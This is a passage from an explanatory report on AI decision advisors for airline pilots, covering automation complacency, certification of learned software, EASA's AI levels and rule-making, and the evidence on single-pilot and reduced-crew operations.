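The last part would distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of habit. If pilots who had used an advisor missed more faults than other pilots when given no warning, but found them as easily when warned, they would have lost the habit of looking. If they did worse with and without a warning, they would probably have lost skill. Retesting some of them after a month without the advisor would show whether the effect fades, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect.

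The study would have to be large. Suppose 75% of pilots with the plain table notice a planted fault, compared with 60% of those who have used an advisor. With one fault per pilot, researchers would need about 150 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They might need twice as many if pilots from the same base tend to perform alike. Planting several faults per pilot would reduce the number of pilots needed, but pilots who have encountered one fault will be watching for more.

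The researchers would also have to record what pilots did during the year, such as how often they opened the advisor and how much they flew by hand. Without those records, a finding of no difference could mean the advisor was harmless or that hardly anyone used it. A year may be too short for experienced captains to lose much skill, so the study should include new first officers, who have more left to learn.

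## Certification and the pressure to remove a pilot

Before an airliner can carry a new system, its manufacturer has to show a regulator what would happen if the system failed. Engineers grade each possible failure by its effect on the flight, and worse failures have to be rarer. A "major" failure, such as one that adds a lot to the pilots' workload, should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one, which could destroy the aircraft, no more than about once in a billion hours.

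An AI advisor doesn't move the controls, so its failures can look mild. If it goes blank, the pilots can usually manage without it. Believable but wrong advice is more dangerous, especially if the pilot doesn't check it. If a manufacturer assumes pilots are careful rather than complacent, it will rate this failure as less severe and have an easier standard to meet.

### Tracing software to a requirement

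Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't estimate its failure rate as they would a pump's. Regulators look instead at how developers built it. Under the usual industry standard, DO-178C, developers break each requirement into smaller ones, link those to the code and test the code against them.

Suppose an advisor must mark a runway red when the crosswind exceeds 33 knots. An inspector can find the line of code that makes the comparison and the tests that check it at 33 and 34 knots.

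A model might instead learn to recommend airports from thousands of past diversions. The crosswind would then affect its answers through millions of numbers adjusted in training, none of which is the 33-knot limit. The developers could count how often the model recommends a runway with too much crosswind, but they couldn't point to the code that prevents it. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), acknowledged in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that breaking down requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves, because the behaviour can't be separated from the data and the training.

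EASA therefore wants evidence about the data as well as the software. Developers would have to show how they selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent the conditions the system will meet, and how well the model handles cases it was not trained on.

Testing can't easily fill the gap. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 hours, a developer would need about 300,000 hours of realistic operation without a failure, or 34 years of running one system continuously. The developer might have to repeat the test after retraining the model.

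Several of the diversion recommenders tested with pilots, including DLR's NICo application, rank airports by a fixed formula, so their developers could trace the software to its requirements in the ordinary way. But tracing shows only that software meets its requirements, so if nobody wrote one about hospitals, a fully traced recommender would still send a heart attack patient to Alder.

### On the panel or on a tablet

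Equipment installed in the aircraft is part of the approved design, and later changes to it need approval too. An application on a pilot's tablet usually follows an easier route. The airline gets permission from its aviation authority to use it, and the main condition in both Europe and the US is that a failure or misuse should have no more than a minor effect on safety. Electronic charts and take-off calculators qualify.

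This route is attractive for an advisor because developers can update a tablet application quickly and needn't connect it to anything that steers the aircraft. But a take-off calculator can produce dangerous speeds from a mistyped weight, and treating such an error as minor makes sense only if the crew will catch it.

EASA suggests a similar principle for AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it should if people rely on the output without that verification. This is sensible, but the research on complacency shows that people check a tool's output less when it is usually right. A pilot might check the output thoroughly enough to count as verification when the airline introduces the tool, but only glance at it a year later, even though the software hasn't changed.

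### Europe's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how they divide the work with people. The examples here are illustrative:

| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software that cleans up sensor data for other systems |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | A table that marks icy runways, or a recommended diversion |
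| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | An assistant that reprograms the route while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A system that lands the aircraft after the pilot collapses |

An AI advisor is at Level 1, and an AI co-pilot is at Level 2 or 3. EASA's 2024 guidance divides Level 1 into help with information and help with choosing. This boundary seemed to matter most in the research on stages of automation, although the red marks in the Hamburg problem showed that help with information can also steer a choice.

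EASA says a system should give explanations that suit the situation in which people use it. It recognises that users may trust a system too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Regulators should ask how pilots can override the system, what training they need, and whether their expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. After approval, someone should also watch for misuse and falling performance.

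The question about a realistic role is the most demanding of these. A manufacturer's safety case may rely on a pilot catching one wrong recommendation after several hundred good ones, and simulator evidence suggests that many pilots won't. But EASA's paper presents these as questions for early discussions and sets no pass mark. In its 2024 guidance, EASA also asks developers to assess the risk that users will lose skills and to reduce it through training, but an assessment on paper is much weaker than a requirement to retest pilots.

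### How far the rules have come

EASA's AI rules were still unfinished in autumn 2026. Its second concept paper, in March 2024, gave developers guidance on Levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

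In June, EASA (2026) published a draft third concept paper. The draft adds Level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August. In its September conference paper, EASA still described the specifications as proposed and did not list the second proposal among its recent work. It named large language models as an emerging technology to discuss at a meeting that month.

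In the US, the FAA appears to be at an earlier stage. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a non-binding plan for developing methods. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. It proposes starting with low-risk applications, and advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because the people who design and use it remain responsible. As of October 2026, the FAA doesn't seem to have proposed an equivalent of EASA's specifications. A company installing a learned advisor in a US airliner would probably have to agree with the FAA, case by case, on how to satisfy rules written for conventional software.

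### What airlines could save

On long flights, airlines often carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting and stay within the limits on their working hours. In extended minimum-crew operations, an airline would carry two, and one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly alone in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

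Neither is currently legal for airliners in Europe. According to EASA, two pilots must be at the controls of any jet and of any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. US rules also require at least two pilots when airlines fly large aircraft.

The main attraction of removing a pilot is lower cost. Travel Tomorrow, a news site, reports that EASA, in a working paper for ICAO, named lower operating costs as one reason for reducing crews. But Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expected no economic benefit from having one pilot at the controls during cruise under the present limits on working hours. Airlines and manufacturers would have to pay for new cockpit systems, procedures and training. Savings would come only if regulators let two pilots work longer because each had rested on board, and the researchers found no sign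 that this was planned.

An advisor developed for two-pilot crews could still be used to argue for flying with one pilot. After a simulator study for the same project, the researchers suggested a system that assesses the weather and landing distance at alternative airports. They said it could give a lone pilot a "second" opinion and also help a full crew.

An AI advisor would need stronger evidence to be certified for use by a lone pilot than by a crew of two, even if the software were identical. A second pilot might notice a wrong recommendation. If the advisor replaces that pilot, its errors are more likely to affect the flight.

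### Nine crews and a closed airport

EASA commissioned the research from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, with DLR. For *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. One pilot from each crew left the simulator while the other flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger became steadily more ill, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed.

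The lone pilot could call the colleague back, which took about two minutes. The returning pilot was then supposed to wait 15 minutes before acting or joining in decisions, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

All nine lone pilots carried out the hydraulic checklist correctly, but there were problems:

- Three rated their mental workload during the hydraulic failure at 8 or more out of 10, although the autopilot was available throughout.
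- One accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure. He noticed because this set off another warning.
- One chose to divert to an airport that was closed. He realised his mistake while explaining the decision to his returning colleague.
- In six of the nine crews, the returning pilot broke the 15-minute rule during the hydraulic failure. Several pilots called it unrealistic.

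Almost all the pilots also worried about pressure not to wake a colleague for a false alarm, especially if the colleague was the captain. If airlines used solo cruising to extend flights, calling the other pilot back early might mean giving up on reaching the destination.

The test doesn't show how much worse one pilot performs than two, because no crew faced the same events with both pilots present from the start. It probably also made reduced crews look better, because the resting pilots waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar and never slept.

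A second experiment, in an A320 simulator, examined sleep and fatigue. According to the final report, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as without one, but by then the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit.

The final report also raises practical objections. The pilot flying alone would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask.

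### Equivalent safety not demonstrated

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This is weaker than a finding that reduced crews are unsafe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned, so nobody could judge how well those systems would replace a pilot. EASA likewise says the conclusion is based on today's cockpit.

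An experiment with nine crews could not have demonstrated equivalence. Even if all nine had handled an emergency perfectly, the true success rate could have been as low as 72% at the usual 95% confidence level. The conclusion depends mainly on the researchers' analysis of what the second pilot does and what could replace it. That analysis seems a sound basis for refusing permission but a poor one for estimating how many accidents reduced crews would cause.

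In January 2025, before the final report appeared, EASA moved its target for a decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). It now plans to focus on "smart cockpit" technology for two-pilot crews, and to consider new ways of operating only if the technology is shown to improve safety there. EASA does not seem to have approved reduced crews since.

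This order is sensible. Two-pilot flights can show whether a drowsiness detector works, but because a colleague is still in the next seat, they can't show how a lone pilot would behave when monitored only by the detector.

### What each side says

Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 to allow solo cruising, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus argued that new technology would let crews "better organise their presence in the cockpit" during the cruise. Pilots would have more chances to sleep, but Rutten and colleagues could not say whether the pilots would be less tired, since each would also spend hours alone at the controls.

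EASA's stated aim has been to write rules that let a pilot fly alone during cruise while keeping flights at least as safe as they are with two pilots. It wants better cockpit design, help with decisions, a way to cope with a pilot who collapses, and protection against security threats.

European pilots called the plan "a gamble with safety" in The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit*. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, argued in a position paper that reduced crews would take highly qualified safety professionals off the flight deck, and that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. The international pilots' federation welcomed the European study but called it "not a final verdict" in a statement reprinted in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. In the US, according to ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025),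 EASA's change of focus has not ended the pressure to allow reduced crews.

Manufacturers would have new aircraft to sell and pilots have jobs to protect, so both groups have a stake in the outcome. The pilots' position is closer to the present evidence, and the manufacturers' depends on equipment that outsiders have not been able to test.

### Whether a second pilot prevents complacency

Pilots can keep each other awake, but it's less clear that they keep each other sceptical of the automation. In the experiments by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, automation bias persisted in two-person crews, and three pilots missed the falling airspeed at San Francisco. In the A350 study, three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, although the hydraulic failure had not affected it. The longer calculated landing distance ruled out every nearby airport, so they flew to London, about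 an hour further, despite an instruction to land as soon as possible. They may have wanted the extra margin, but if it was a mistake, the second pilot did not correct it after returning.

Pilots can fall asleep even in ordinary crews, and many who answered the project's survey said they had done so or had seen a colleague asleep.

A second pilot adds less protection when both pilots tend to miss the same faults. For example, if each pilot misses 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. But if 10% of faults fool everyone who reads the same display, and only the rest of each pilot's misses are unrelated, both will miss about 11%. The second pilot then almost halves the number of missed faults, instead of cutting it by 80%.

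An AI advisor could do better than a second pilot, but only if it used a separate source of information. Checking is also only part of the second pilot's job:

| What the second pilot does | What a machine would have to do | What the European study found |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that a colleague is unwell | Detect subtle changes about as fast as a person, which took 90 seconds on average in a 1971 simulation | Present sensors are less accurate, and pilots may reject intrusive ones |
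| Checks actions and decisions | Check them against separate information | Possible for some predictable tasks, with no solution yet for the rest |
| Shares the work in an emergency | Take on enough tasks without confusing the pilot | Some lone pilots were near their limit |
| Listens to a colleague's reasoning | Ask for the reasoning and respond usefully | The study did not test a machine in this role |

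The last row may be the easiest for a machine to handle. The pilot who chose the closed airport found the error himself when he had to explain his choice to someone. The researchers suggested that pilots explain decisions aloud to a rubber duck. An advisor that asked "Why this airport?" might have helped him find the error several minutes earlier. Such a question would help a pilot who has the right information but hasn't used it, though not one who has collapsed.

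Removing a pilot could improve or weaken pilots' skills. Three pilots who share the landings equally each land on one flight in three, while two would each land on every other flight. Solo cruising could therefore give long-haul pilots, who make few landings, more practice. First officers learn to make a captain's decisions by flying beside captains, and single-pilot operations would remove that training, which is harder to replace than landing practice.

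### What an approval test would measure

If regulators wanted an advisor to keep pilots engaged and preserve their skills, they would have to test for both. A demonstration in which everything works, followed by a questionnaire, would not be enough.

To test attention, examiners could have pilots fly several uneventful hours in a simulator with the advisor working properly. An instrument would then drift without setting off a warning, and the advisor would not flag it. The examiners would time how long the pilots took to notice and compare the results with those of pilots who had no advisor.

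The test of decisions should include good advice, wrong advice and advice that omits an important fact. Examiners should score the airport the pilot chooses, not whether the pilot agreed with the advisor, and report the results for good and bad advice separately. Otherwise a large benefit on easy problems could hide serious harm on a few difficult ones.

Pilots' skills fade too slowly for any test before approval to measure the loss. A regulator could instead approve an advisor provisionally and make full approval conditional on a year-long comparison of that kind. EASA already wants operators to watch for misuse after an AI system enters service, so monitoring pilots' skills would extend an existing idea.

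An application to remove a pilot would need to compare reduced crews directly with two-pilot crews facing the same events, and the resting pilots would have to be asleep. The regulator would also have to decide in advance how large a difference still counts as equivalent. Suppose two-pilot crews catch 90% of planted errors, and the regulator will accept a drop of up to five percentage points. With one error per crew, the researchers would need about 450 crews of each kind for an 80% chance of showing that any drop is within that limit, even if the reduced crews were exactly as good. Planting several errors in each flight would reduce that number, but nine crews would still be far too few.

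The regulator should also decide in advance what it will do if pilots' skills decline. It could require more simulator practice, make airlines switch the advisor off on some flights, or withdraw approval. By the time the first results arrive, airlines will have bought the system and built their schedules around it, so approval will be much harder to withdraw.
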